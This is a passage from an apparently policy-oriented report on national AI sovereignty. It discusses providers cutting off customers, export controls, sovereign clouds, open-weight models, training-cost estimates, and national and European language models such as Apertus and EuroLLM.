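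Dependence can also grow when the foreign model gets better. Suppose the provider raises its score in the poorly served language to 90%, and the ministry then moves all its questions, a million a year, to that model. If the ministry's own fallback model still scores 60%, losing access to the foreign one would cause 300,000 extra wrong answers a year. If the ministry had raised its fallback to 75% through continued pretraining, the figure would be 150,000. A state that wants better service without more dependence has to improve its fallback too.

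The time needed to switch matters more when the replacement is good. If the ministry whose language is well served takes two weeks to switch, about 38,000 questions go unanswered, nearly as many as the extra wrong answers the replacement gives over the following year.

This loss also weakens a ministry's leverage. Losing a $10,000 helpline contract, as in the earlier example, would barely affect the provider, while the ministry would have to rebuild a public service. The ministry would have more leverage if the provider risked losing a whole national market.

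### When companies have cut off customers

The best-known cases of 2025 involved Microsoft and mostly concerned office software and cloud services. On 18 July, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian company Rosneft holds 49.13%. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost access to Outlook and Teams. Nayara temporarily turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. It also sued Microsoft, arguing that neither Indian nor American law justified the suspension.

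The Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the scheduled hearing, according to the trade-compliance journal WorldECR (2025). The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, and Nayara described the outcome as a decision in its favour. But Nayara withdrew its petition once the services were back (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*), so the case gives little guidance on whether Microsoft was entitled to suspend them. The episode shows that European sanctions can lead an American company to cut off an Indian customer within days, and that a company can replace its email quickly, at least as a stopgap.

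In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to the Swiss provider Proton Mail, as JusticeInfo recounts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended services to the court. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* helps reconcile the two accounts by explaining that someone disconnected Khan's account while the court as a whole kept its service. Microsoft maintains that the court itself decided who had access. Whoever made the decision, an official of an international court lost access to his email because of American sanctions.

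A provider can also withdraw services on its own judgement. After *The Guardian* published allegations about an Israeli military unit in August 2025, Microsoft reviewed them and disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith announced the decision in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* and wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. Many people welcomed the decision, but it relied on the same power that worries governments elsewhere.

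The largest withdrawal of AI models came in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the legal scholar Rozenshtein found it plausible that the government had this authority but considered the facts unclear.

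The US government let Anthropic give a small group of vetted users access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order even cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

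Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the US export control was hard to sustain while other companies offered comparable capabilities. That probably contributed, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards, and the shutdown hurt American customers. A future order could be easier to sustain if companies learn to verify nationality, because then only foreigners would lose access. Models that perform comparably in English may not be comparable substitutes in Shona.

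More selective limits have followed. By July, the Trump administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that different countries could receive different versions of the same American system. AI companies had already set some limits themselves. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and in September 2025 Anthropic excluded companies more than half owned by firms from regions it does not serve, such as China, wherever they operate.

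A provider can also withhold new models. On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Customers keep the models they have, and the pause applies to Americans as well as foreigners. It could still matter more in some languages than in others, because Anthropic's strongest models improved markedly across languages during 2026, and speakers of the languages that are still behind therefore have more to gain from the next release.

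### Sovereign clouds from American companies

The American companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon now sell "sovereign" cloud services, which they say will give foreign governments more control. Meinhardt and colleagues sorted these services by who operates them.

In the most basic version, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but adds controls, such as a guarantee that data stays in the country. Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so it cannot read their data. This protects against surveillance much better than against suspension, because the company can still switch the service off. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues see such promises as an implicit admission that the controls do not remove American jurisdiction.

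In a partner-run cloud, a local company operates American technology. Two French examples are S3NS, which is controlled by the defence company Thales and uses Google's cloud, and Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Local operation makes it harder for American authorities to demand data, but the operator still relies on an American company for the technology. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is staffed only by EU residents and is separate from Amazon's other systems, but because Amazon owns it, it offers less legal protection against such demands.

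Disconnected clouds run inside a customer's own secure buildings, sometimes without any internet connection. They give the best protection against a sudden shutdown and are mostly for defence and intelligence agencies, but some experts doubt that all of them are as isolated as advertised. They also need someone to bring in new software and models, so they would gradually become outdated if a dispute stopped these deliveries.

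Other companies sell chips and models. Nvidia has led or supported "AI factories", ready-made computing centres, in 25 countries, and sovereign AI reportedly brings in about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. The centres give many local developers their first access to powerful chips but also tie them to Nvidia's software. Companies can also withdraw investment, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it shelved its planned Stargate data centre project in Britain.

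Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these offers mostly rearrange dependence instead of ending it. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the four researchers consults for Google, but the conclusion is unfavorable to the sellers.

### What open weights change

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government decides. In the illustration above, *f* is the quality of the best model the ministry can keep. For most countries, this will be an open-weight model or their own adaptation of one.

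Downloadable model weights protect a country from losing access to a foreign provider only if it has already downloaded them and has machines to run them. Those machines may also be in a foreign company's cloud. The country also needs staff who know how to run the models. CSET, the Georgetown research centre, gives the example of Zhipu, which sells foreign governments Chinese models and hardware to run on their own premises. A country such as Kenya or Malaysia could host this system itself and still depend on Zhipu for the technology, unless local staff could maintain it without the company.

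The protection a downloaded model offers also weakens with time, because its developer can keep later versions closed. A model downloaded in 2026 will not include laws passed in 2028, and its performance in Igbo will improve only if someone trains it further. A government that adapts the model regularly also gives its own engineers practice.

Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing's policies matter a great deal to countries that rely on these models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the Chinese government might not keep supporting open models. In July 2026, Xi Jinping publicly called for open-source development and sharing, while his commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about possible limits on foreign access.

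On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft targets the highest-ranked models. It covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). This is the reverse of what a foreign government would want, because the draft restricts the access that would let it run a model itself and leaves untouched the access that a provider can end at any time.

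China's draft export controls would not apply to technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so a country can keep the Chinese models it has downloaded. Exports of open-source technology would qualify for simplified licensing, and the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Few foreign public services would want the technologies that the draft would ban from export. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that these are core technology from large models trained on key sensitive national data, and from agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

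The main uncertainty is about future models, because an official can delay even a simplified licence. Schaefer predicted in July that China might let foreigners use a new model online at once but release the weights only after a security review. Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November, and exporters already have to register certain transfers before the final rules are issued. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written in July, advised companies that rely on Chinese open models to keep a backup provider. That is sensible advice for governments too, though for many languages a backup of similar quality may not exist.

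### What governments mean by sovereignty

A government can claim AI sovereignty under very different arrangements. The World Economic Forum emphasizes domestic capabilities that reduce reliance on foreign technology, while IBM emphasizes control over infrastructure, data, models and operations. South Korea's lead strategist has called for "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues use a less demanding definition, under which a state can still rely on others for parts of its AI as long as it can make its own decisions about the technology.

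A version of ChatGPT that runs in a domestic data centre and works well in the national language would not be a sovereign model in the sense used here, because nobody in the country could inspect or change it without OpenAI's consent. A government could still call it sovereign because it keeps data in the country. A downloaded Chinese model running on a ministry's own Nvidia chips would count as a sovereign model, but both models would fail the South Korean test.

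In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Tanner, Kerry and colleagues argue that almost no country can control every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data and models. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, concentrates on those it can realistically reduce, uses several suppliers, and writes contracts that make it easy to switch. They warn that sovereign systems can perform worse than foreign ones, leave expensive facilities unused and help governments control their citizens.

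Brookings ranks China as a leader at every layer, yet US controls on advanced chips still hold Chinese developers back, which supports the argument. Brookings takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, all of which would lose from a turn towards domestic suppliers. It says that donations do not influence its findings, and readers need not trust it to accept that most countries cannot make their own advanced chips.

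The case for domestic control is strongest where one country depends on another much more than the reverse. Four months after Tanner and colleagues published their report, the US government cut off every foreign user of two models. Users who had spread their work across several American companies would have had no protection against a broader order. Building skills and machines takes years, so a country has to start before it needs them. A government that can run its own model, even a weaker one, can also refuse a provider's bad terms with less fear of the consequences. These arguments do not require control of every layer, and they are weakest for chips, where independence is hardest to achieve and a cutoff takes effect most slowly.

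Few companies serve languages such as Igbo or Chichewa well, so advice to use several suppliers helps less for these languages than for Spanish or Japanese. A contract that makes switching easy is of little use if the next provider's model is much worse. In such cases, controlling the model and how it is tested in the language is worth more than having a domestic data centre full of imported chips, and it should cost less if the country adapts an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch.

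## How a national-language model is built and what it costs

A government that wants a model for its own language can pretrain one from scratch, continue pretraining an open-weight model, or fine-tune an existing model on examples. It can also use a foreign model unchanged and add local documents and translation. In the examples below, pretraining uses about 70,000 times as much compute as fine-tuning but does not give the government proportionally more control.

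### Estimating the compute

A simple rule gives the approximate compute for a training run:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

An operation is one multiplication or addition. To predict the next token, a model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes 2 operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or about 4 more per parameter.

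Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²², or 1/350 as many.

Converting operations into time requires knowing a chip's speed in actual training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters on 4,096 Nvidia chips, each processing 723 tokens per second. At 420 billion operations per token, each chip performed about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 1.1 × 10¹⁸ per GPU-hour (one hour of work by one chip).

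The table below uses $2 per GPU-hour, the rate implied by two models for which *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists both GPU-hours and cost in dollars. The fine-tuning example assumes a million questions and answers of 500 tokens each.

| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 million | $11.5 million |
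| Continued pretraining, 30 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.8 × 10²² | 16,500 | $33,000 |
| Fine-tuning, 30 billion parameters, 500 million tokens | 9 × 10¹⁹ | about 80 | about $160 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues report 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus, so the rule comes within 7% on both. The agreement in hours proves little because the speed used here came from Apertus, so other models are a better test. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only the 37 billion it uses for each token count in this calculation. The rule predicts 3.0 million GPU-hours for its 14.8 trillion tokens, and its developer reported 2.8 million. For a 70-billion-parameter version of Singapore's SEA-LION, which was trained on 200 billion extra tokens, the rule predicts about 77,000 GPU-hours, against 76,160 reported. That match is partly luck, since the reported hours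 include instruction tuning and the chips were different.

These costs cover one successful training run. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that all the compute used in development, including experiments, costs 1.2 to 4 times as much as the final run, which would raise $11.5 million to between $14 million and $46 million. Salaries, data and machines cost extra. Brazil has set aside $200 million for a national model, according to *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025).

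### Pretraining from scratch: Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, write that a new public supercomputer, Alps, prompted the decision to build the model. Nearly 11,000 suitable chips were already in place, so the marginal cost was low. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that this and related models received over 10 million GPU-hours, plus money from the universities' governing board.

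The training text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is not in English. The team used only openly available text and excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling through robots.txt, a file stating what automated visitors may collect. It also applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to older copies of the web. It removed personal data and toxic content, and used a training method that makes the model less likely to repeat passages word for word. The weights, code, data recipes and intermediate versions are all public, whereas the makers of most open-weight models keep their training data secret.

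The core of the work took about eight months. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes repeated crashes from a Linux fault first patched in 2022, a storm that interrupted the lake-water cooling, and internet providers that mistook the team's requests for fresh robots.txt files for an attack. Faults that hardly matter on one machine can stop a large job. In later work on reinforcement learning, one error had a 0.6% chance of occurring at small scale, but the chance of it occurring on at least one of 256 machines was 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶, or about 79%. The technical report lists a core team of 17 and some 70 other contributors, a group that many countries could not assemble.

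In return, the Swiss decide what the model is trained on and when to change it, and nobody can withdraw it. They still depend on foreign suppliers to build it. Nvidia supplied the chips and the American company HPE supplied the network, and engineers from both helped to fix faults. The team screened the instruction-tuning examples, partly for ideological sensitivity, using a classifier based on Alibaba's Qwen3, which it chose after testing several on samples that volunteers had labelled.

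Ibrahim (2026), in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports four million downloads of the model and at least 70 known deployments. Martin Jaggi, who co-leads the project, said in an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m that the Federal Supreme Court has run a pilot. The Basel news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to CSCS (2026). The Zurich digital agency Liip has not yet used it for clients. In Liip's tests, Apertus does worse than commercial models at keeping every statement faithful to the sources supplied.

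A project like this can fail before release because of crashes, lost staff or too little text, or afterwards because nobody keeps the model current. Apertus's knowledge ended in spring 2024, over a year before its release. In the ti&m interview, Jaggi said an entirely new model was planned for the end of 2026, but by September the official roadmap listed it for 2027.

### Continued pretraining of an open-weight model

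To build a model by continued pretraining, a team collects and cleans text in its own language, trains an existing model on it, and then tunes the model to follow instructions. The compute in the table costs $33,000, which a university department can afford.

Text is harder to find. The 100 billion tokens in the example are more than 160,000 times the amount of Javanese in mC4, the multilingual collection described earlier. Some of the missing text has never been online. Lu and colleagues write that the SEA-LION developers had to conduct field interviews to collect material on rural farming and the lives of migrant workers. Copyright holders also raised their prices after well-known lawsuits against AI companies. Synthetic text, written by another model, is cheaper, but people have to check it, and it can repeat that model's mistakes.

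The new training can also damage the model, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It adjusts the same weights that hold the model's English and mathematics, so a model trained only on Khmer for weeks may get worse at both. Developers usually mix in text similar to the model's earlier training data. Falcon-H1-Arabic, a model from the United Arab Emirates, was trained on 156 billion tokens of English alongside 161 billion of Arabic, presumably in part for this reason. Such a mixture roughly doubles the compute needed for a given amount of local text.

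The government gets a model that nobody can withdraw, but it cannot see most of the base model's training data, which matters if some of that data came from state media. Fully open models avoid this problem. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Ibrahim that his team chose Apertus as the base for one version of SEA-LION because it needed to know exactly what was in the training data. The adapted model usually also inherits the original tokeniser, and with it any extra tokens needed to encode the local language.

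If the developer of the base model stops releasing new versions, the country must eventually move its work to another base. It can reuse the collected text and tests but not the weights, so the text and tests are the longer-lasting investment. A country that controls its own base avoids this problem but has to pay for every update. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, is a case of continued pretraining. According to Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, including images and audio. By the rule, that took about 770,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at the same price.

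### Fine-tuning alone

Fine-tuning teaches a model how to respond, using pairs of requests and good answers. A cheaper form, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Writing the examples costs far more than running the chips. If a nurse or lawyer spends 15 minutes on each, 10,000 examples take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Fine-tuning works well when the base model is already proficient in the language and needs training for a specific task. The canton of Ticino translates administrative documents with a fine-tuned model, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. The canton's migration office handles personal papers in several languages and cannot easily send them to a commercial service.

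Fine-tuning adds little local knowledge. In Takase and Honda's tests, that knowledge depended on large amounts of local text. A model that is weak in Igbo may learn to answer in the tone of a health worker and still give wrong medical advice. A government can be sure of keeping the fine-tuned model only if it holds the weights.

### A foreign model with local data around it

The last method, retrieval-augmented generation, involves no training and instead supplies the model with documents alongside each question. When a citizen asks a question in Hausa, the system searches a database of official documents and passes the best matches to the model with the question. If the model handles Hausa badly, the system translates the question into English before searching and translates the answer back into Hausa.

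The government needs well-organised documents, a search system, a translator and people to test how these work together. In the earlier example, a million helpline conversations of 2,000 tokens each cost $10,000. Adding 3,000 tokens of retrieved documents to each conversation raises the cost to $25,000. The $11.5 million for one pretraining run would pay for 460 million of these longer conversations, so price alone is little reason for a small country to pretrain a model.

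The government controls the documents and can replace the model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* describes how the company recently replaced one OpenAI model with a newer one in ZüriCityGPT, a tool that answers questions about Zurich, and tested Apertus 1.5 on the same collection of documents. But the model's provider can still withdraw it or change its filters.

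Errors can occur at each stage. Ibrahim reports that in Liip's tests, a wrong answer about Zurich's population arose partly because the search system had not retrieved the most recent source, a problem that a better model would not have fixed. For languages such as Hausa, translation is the more likely weak point, because a system that mistranslates the question will search for the wrong documents.

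### Deciding whether to buy or build

Lu and colleagues arrange the options by increasing cost and control, from paying for a foreign API to pretraining from scratch. Between these, a government can license a commercial model and tune it, or form a joint venture with a technology company. They then judge the choice from seven perspectives:

| Perspective | Favours building | Favours buying |
|---|---|---|
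| Sovereignty | The state must set the model's rules on politics and keep it running in a crisis | The task is routine and several suppliers offer it |
| Privacy, safety and security | Data must stay under national law | The data are not sensitive |
| Cost | Use is heavy and steady | Use is light and there is little money to start with |
| Economic development | The country wants a research-based technology sector | Its economy will mainly use AI |
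| Resources | It has chips, electricity and strong universities | It cannot keep skilled engineers |
| National context | Minority languages and local law matter | Global companies already serve the language well |
| Changing costs | Waiting lets other countries' experience pull further ahead | Prices are falling and open models are improving |

From the last perspective, a government should revisit its choice when a supplier changes its prices or policies, when open models improve sharply, or when the government's own skills have grown. Lu and colleagues call the growing disadvantage of inexperience "capability debt" and suggest small early projects, such as pilot training runs and national benchmarks, that keep open the option of building a model.

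The framework doesn't weight its criteria, so two ministries could fill in the table the same way and reach opposite decisions. It also includes little about population size, although a country of 200 million people can spread the cost over far more users than a country of two million with the same language gap. Several of its writers built SEA-LION or Apertus, but they call full pretraining extremely costly and recommend adapting open models where money or expertise is limited. They also warn that a public model has to compete for users, since three American companies hold 88% of the business market for model APIs.

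They argue that domestic AI skills can strengthen a country's bargaining position with technology companies and neighbouring states, and help it set standards in shared markets. They give reasons for this but no example of it happening.

### National and global models compared

The Apertus team tested its model against American and Chinese open-weight models of similar size. The four tests below range from general knowledge in English to knowledge of Switzerland. SwitzerlandQA is the team's own test.

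| Score after instruction tuning (%) | MMLU (English) | Global MMLU | INCLUDE (regional exams) | SwitzerlandQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 69.6 | 62.7 | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 87.5 | 77.8 | 71.9 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 86.6 | 77.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| Apertus 8B | 60.9 | 55.7 | 54.3 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 72.4 | 57.1 | 53.4 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 79.1 | 64.0 | 60.7 | 60.7 |

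Apertus compares better with its rivals on more local tests. The large version trails Llama by 18 points on English general knowledge but by 7 on questions about Switzerland. The small version trails both rivals in English but beats them on Switzerland. Llama 3.3, which scores higher than the large Apertus on the Swiss questions, is free to download. So is Google's Gemma 3, which scored 71.0 on them with only 27 billion parameters. At the larger size, Swiss data therefore did not make up for weaker general training. A local advantage is hard to show in Switzerland because global companies already collect a great deal of German, French and Italian data.

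National models have done better elsewhere, at least against models of their own size. Bondarenko and colleagues report that Bulgaria's BgGPT was among the best models on Bulgarian school exams in December 2024 and sometimes beat ChatGPT. They also report that national models in Brazil and Albania beat global ones on local tests. The small Japanese model in Takase and Honda's tests is another example. All these comparisons predate the current frontier models, and national teams often choose the tests themselves.

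Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak, is a more promising case, because global companies have little commercial reason to work on it. Apertus's translation into Romansh clearly improved in 2026, according to *Lia Rumantscha*, an article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com. The organisation that represents Romansh speakers credits part of the gain to its own translation system, which web crawling could not have supplied.

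There is much less evidence on safety. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus performed broadly like other open models on standard safety tests. They also tested it by hand for dangerous advice, medical disinformation and usefulness for propaganda in low-resource languages, and found nothing serious enough to delay release. These checks do not establish whether a national model is safer than a global one in the national language. Swiss AI does not provide an output filter for Apertus 1.5, so a ministry switching to it from a foreign service has to add its own.

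### Whether small national models are soon overtaken

Critics of national models can point out that they fall behind quickly. Federico Magnolfi of the Swiss AI company Artificialy told Ibrahim that Apertus was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Jaggi estimates a smaller gap, with fully open models a few months behind open-weight ones, and those a few months behind the frontier. Benchmark scores are closer to Magnolfi's estimate. Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, about the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023, two and a half years earlier. Five months after Apertus came out, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 88.7% across the 42 languages of Global MMLU, against Apertus's 62.7%. Testing conditions differed, but hardly enough to explain a 26-point gap.

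More chips alone would not have closed the gap. Lu and colleagues estimate that pretraining Llama 3.3 took about 7 million GPU-hours, only a little more than Apertus used. Most of the difference must therefore come from data, experience and the training that follows pretraining. Teo says that full openness rules out some data and lowers performance. Hernández-Cano and colleagues note that they had not yet used reinforcement learning, which improves performance in mathematics and programming. If global models keep improving in smaller languages as they did in 2026, a government could spend years building something its citizens can already get for free.

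"Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," says Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, quoted by CSCS. A model that translates migration files well enough on government premises is useful even if a better one exists abroad. The work also trained people. Swiss engineers traced a network slowdown to a fault in a shared software library, and the library's developers adopted the fix, which now benefits other computing centres. The project also produced reusable public datasets, including some for Romansh and African languages. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that volunteers among the users of Proton's assistant Lumo now share feedback with the researchers, which may give the project more data.

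This reply is convincing on control, but it does not justify pretraining from scratch in most countries. Running an adapted open-weight model gives a ministry nearly the same protection against being cut off, with a small fraction of the compute. Engineers also learn a good deal from adapting and testing a model. Projects lose these skills when staff leave, and Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead engineer can delay a project by months or years. Published datasets help foreign companies as much as domestic ones, which benefits citizens but does not increase a government's leverage.

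Pretraining from scratch makes most sense for a country that already has the computing power and wants to demonstrate a particular way of building AI. Apertus shows that a public team can respect websites' opt-outs, even retroactively, and still train a usable model with 70 billion parameters. A regulator can cite it when a company claims that such rules are unworkable, though the company can point to Apertus's weaker scores.

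## National and shared models in Europe

The European Union has 24 official languages, and AI models serve them very unevenly. German, French, Spanish and Italian have plenty of text online, and *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes a publicly funded European model, classes them as high-resource. For the other languages apart from English, the developers had to combine four web collections.

No European government owns a frontier model. The European Union has a large market and the power to regulate it, so foreign companies follow its AI rules. It now also wants to build models, mainly by giving researchers and companies time on EuroHPC, its network of public supercomputers.

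### Models for all 24 languages

| Project | Parameters | Training text | Languages | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 22.6 billion | about 4 trillion tokens | 24 official and 11 others | Released, follows instructions |
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | 9.1 billion | about 10 trillion tokens | 35 | Released, no chat version yet |
| EUROPA | about 500 billion planned | not announced | 24 official | Due in 2027 |

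OpenEuroLLM is a consortium of 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres with €37.4 million, according to ELLIS Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates it, and AMD Silo AI, owned by the American chipmaker AMD, co-leads it. In December 2025, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of over 10 million GPU-hours on four EuroHPC machines. That is more than Apertus needed for its final training run, though some of the chips are older and slower. Three months later, in *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič still named computing power as the main difficulty.

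The same update promised a model with 8 billion parameters "by next summer". If that meant the summer of 2026, the model came several months late. OpenEuroLLM announced its first official model in December, in *Prelude 9B*. Prelude only continues text. It can't hold a conversation or refuse a request, and its makers advise against using it as a chatbot without further training. They expect to release a tuned version within weeks. According to OpenEuroLLM's page on Prelude, work on a model with 32 billion parameters has begun.

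English, mathematics and code make up about 80% of Prelude's training text. The remaining 2 trillion tokens cover some 34 languages, an average of about 60 billion each, though Maltese and Irish surely got far less. To help fill such gaps, OpenEuroLLM and the EuroLLM team created a multilingual collection of synthetic training data, which carries the risk that a model learns another model's mistakes.

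EuroLLM is a smaller collaboration between universities in Lisbon, Paris and Edinburgh and several companies, supported by EU research grants, Portuguese recovery funds and EuroHPC computing time. The team compared it with other open models on the official EU languages. The first column of the table below shows the share of correct answers on translated MMLU questions. The other two show scores from a program that rates each translation against a reference, on two different test sets.

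| Average over official EU languages | Knowledge (%) | Translation, WMT24++ | Translation, WMT25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | 65.6 | 83.9 | 80.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 61.7 | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 76.0 | 79.7 | 70.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 75.8 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3 32B (Alibaba) | 79.9 | 81.8 | 75.9 |

EuroLLM scores higher than Apertus on knowledge with a third of the parameters. It translates about as well as Google's Gemma on one of the two translation tests, but is 10 points behind it on knowledge. These scores are averages, so a good German score can hide a poor Maltese one, and the models it is compared with all date from 2025. Even so, an Estonian ministry that wanted a downloadable model for translation could have used Gemma with no loss in average quality. EuroLLM is more open, because its team also published its web training data and code.

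English also dominates the examples the team used to refine EuroLLM, at 60%. Other languages make up 20%, and code, mathematics and science the rest. Despite the project's explicit multilingual mission, this mix is fairly similar to that of commercial developers.

### The supercomputer competitions

The EU has moved from several small prizes for model builders to a single large one. The small prizes came from its Large AI Grand Challenge, in which four companies beat 90 others and each won €250,000 and 2 million compute hours, according to Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC's Large AI Grand Challenge*. Each winner had to pretrain a model with at least 30 billion parameters. One of them, Tilde, specialises in Baltic and Slavic languages.

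In February 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the supercomputer network, announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which required a model of at least 400 billion parameters. Only European-controlled companies that had already built models with over 100 billion parameters could lead a bid, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. Few European companies have that experience.

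The European Commission selected EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium includes two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research society. The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, according to heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model*.

The 400-billion-parameter threshold is a poor measure of quality. The rules favour "mixture-of-experts" models such as DeepSeek V3, which activate only some of their parameters for each token, so a model can meet the threshold with far less computing than a model of that size would otherwise need. A minimum score in each of the 24 languages would have been a better test of what the Commission says it wants.

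Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, thinks Europe needs to invest more and European companies have to be willing to buy systems built in Europe, the Taiwanese journalist Yeh reports in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026). Finding willing buyers may be harder, since a supercomputer grant doesn't bring in customers. In October, Domyn released a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, with 4 billion parameters. The company trained it on 13 trillion tokens on Leonardo, the Italian supercomputer also used to train Prelude.

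### Mistral

Mistral, a private company in Paris, sells AI models and publishes the weights of some of them. In the EuroLLM team's comparison, Mistral's model of similar size scored 10 points higher than EuroLLM on knowledge in EU languages and 20 points higher on a programming test, but clearly lower on translation, probably in part because EuroLLM's developers trained it on large collections of translated sentence pairs. Mistral depends on business customers, so it has stronger reasons to work on programming than on smaller languages such as Latvian.

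For a government, Mistral is a compromise between a foreign provider and a public model. An American order like the one that shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026 would not bind a French company directly. But like any developer of open-weight models, Mistral can keep later models closed, and its investors could sell it to a foreign buyer unless a government stopped them. A state can influence Mistral more than OpenAI, mainly through European law and by being a customer, but it can't decide which languages the company works on.

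### National models for smaller languages

Most small countries can't afford a developer like Mistral and have had better results adapting foreign models. INSAIT, the institute in Sofia that built Bulgaria's BgGPT, later made MamayLM, a series of Ukrainian models based on Google's Gemma 3. A Ukrainian developer community made another, Lapa. Both are among the leaders in the Ukrainian government's ranking of models, according to InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026). Bulgaria's work on its own language thus soon helped Ukraine, with little extra pretraining.

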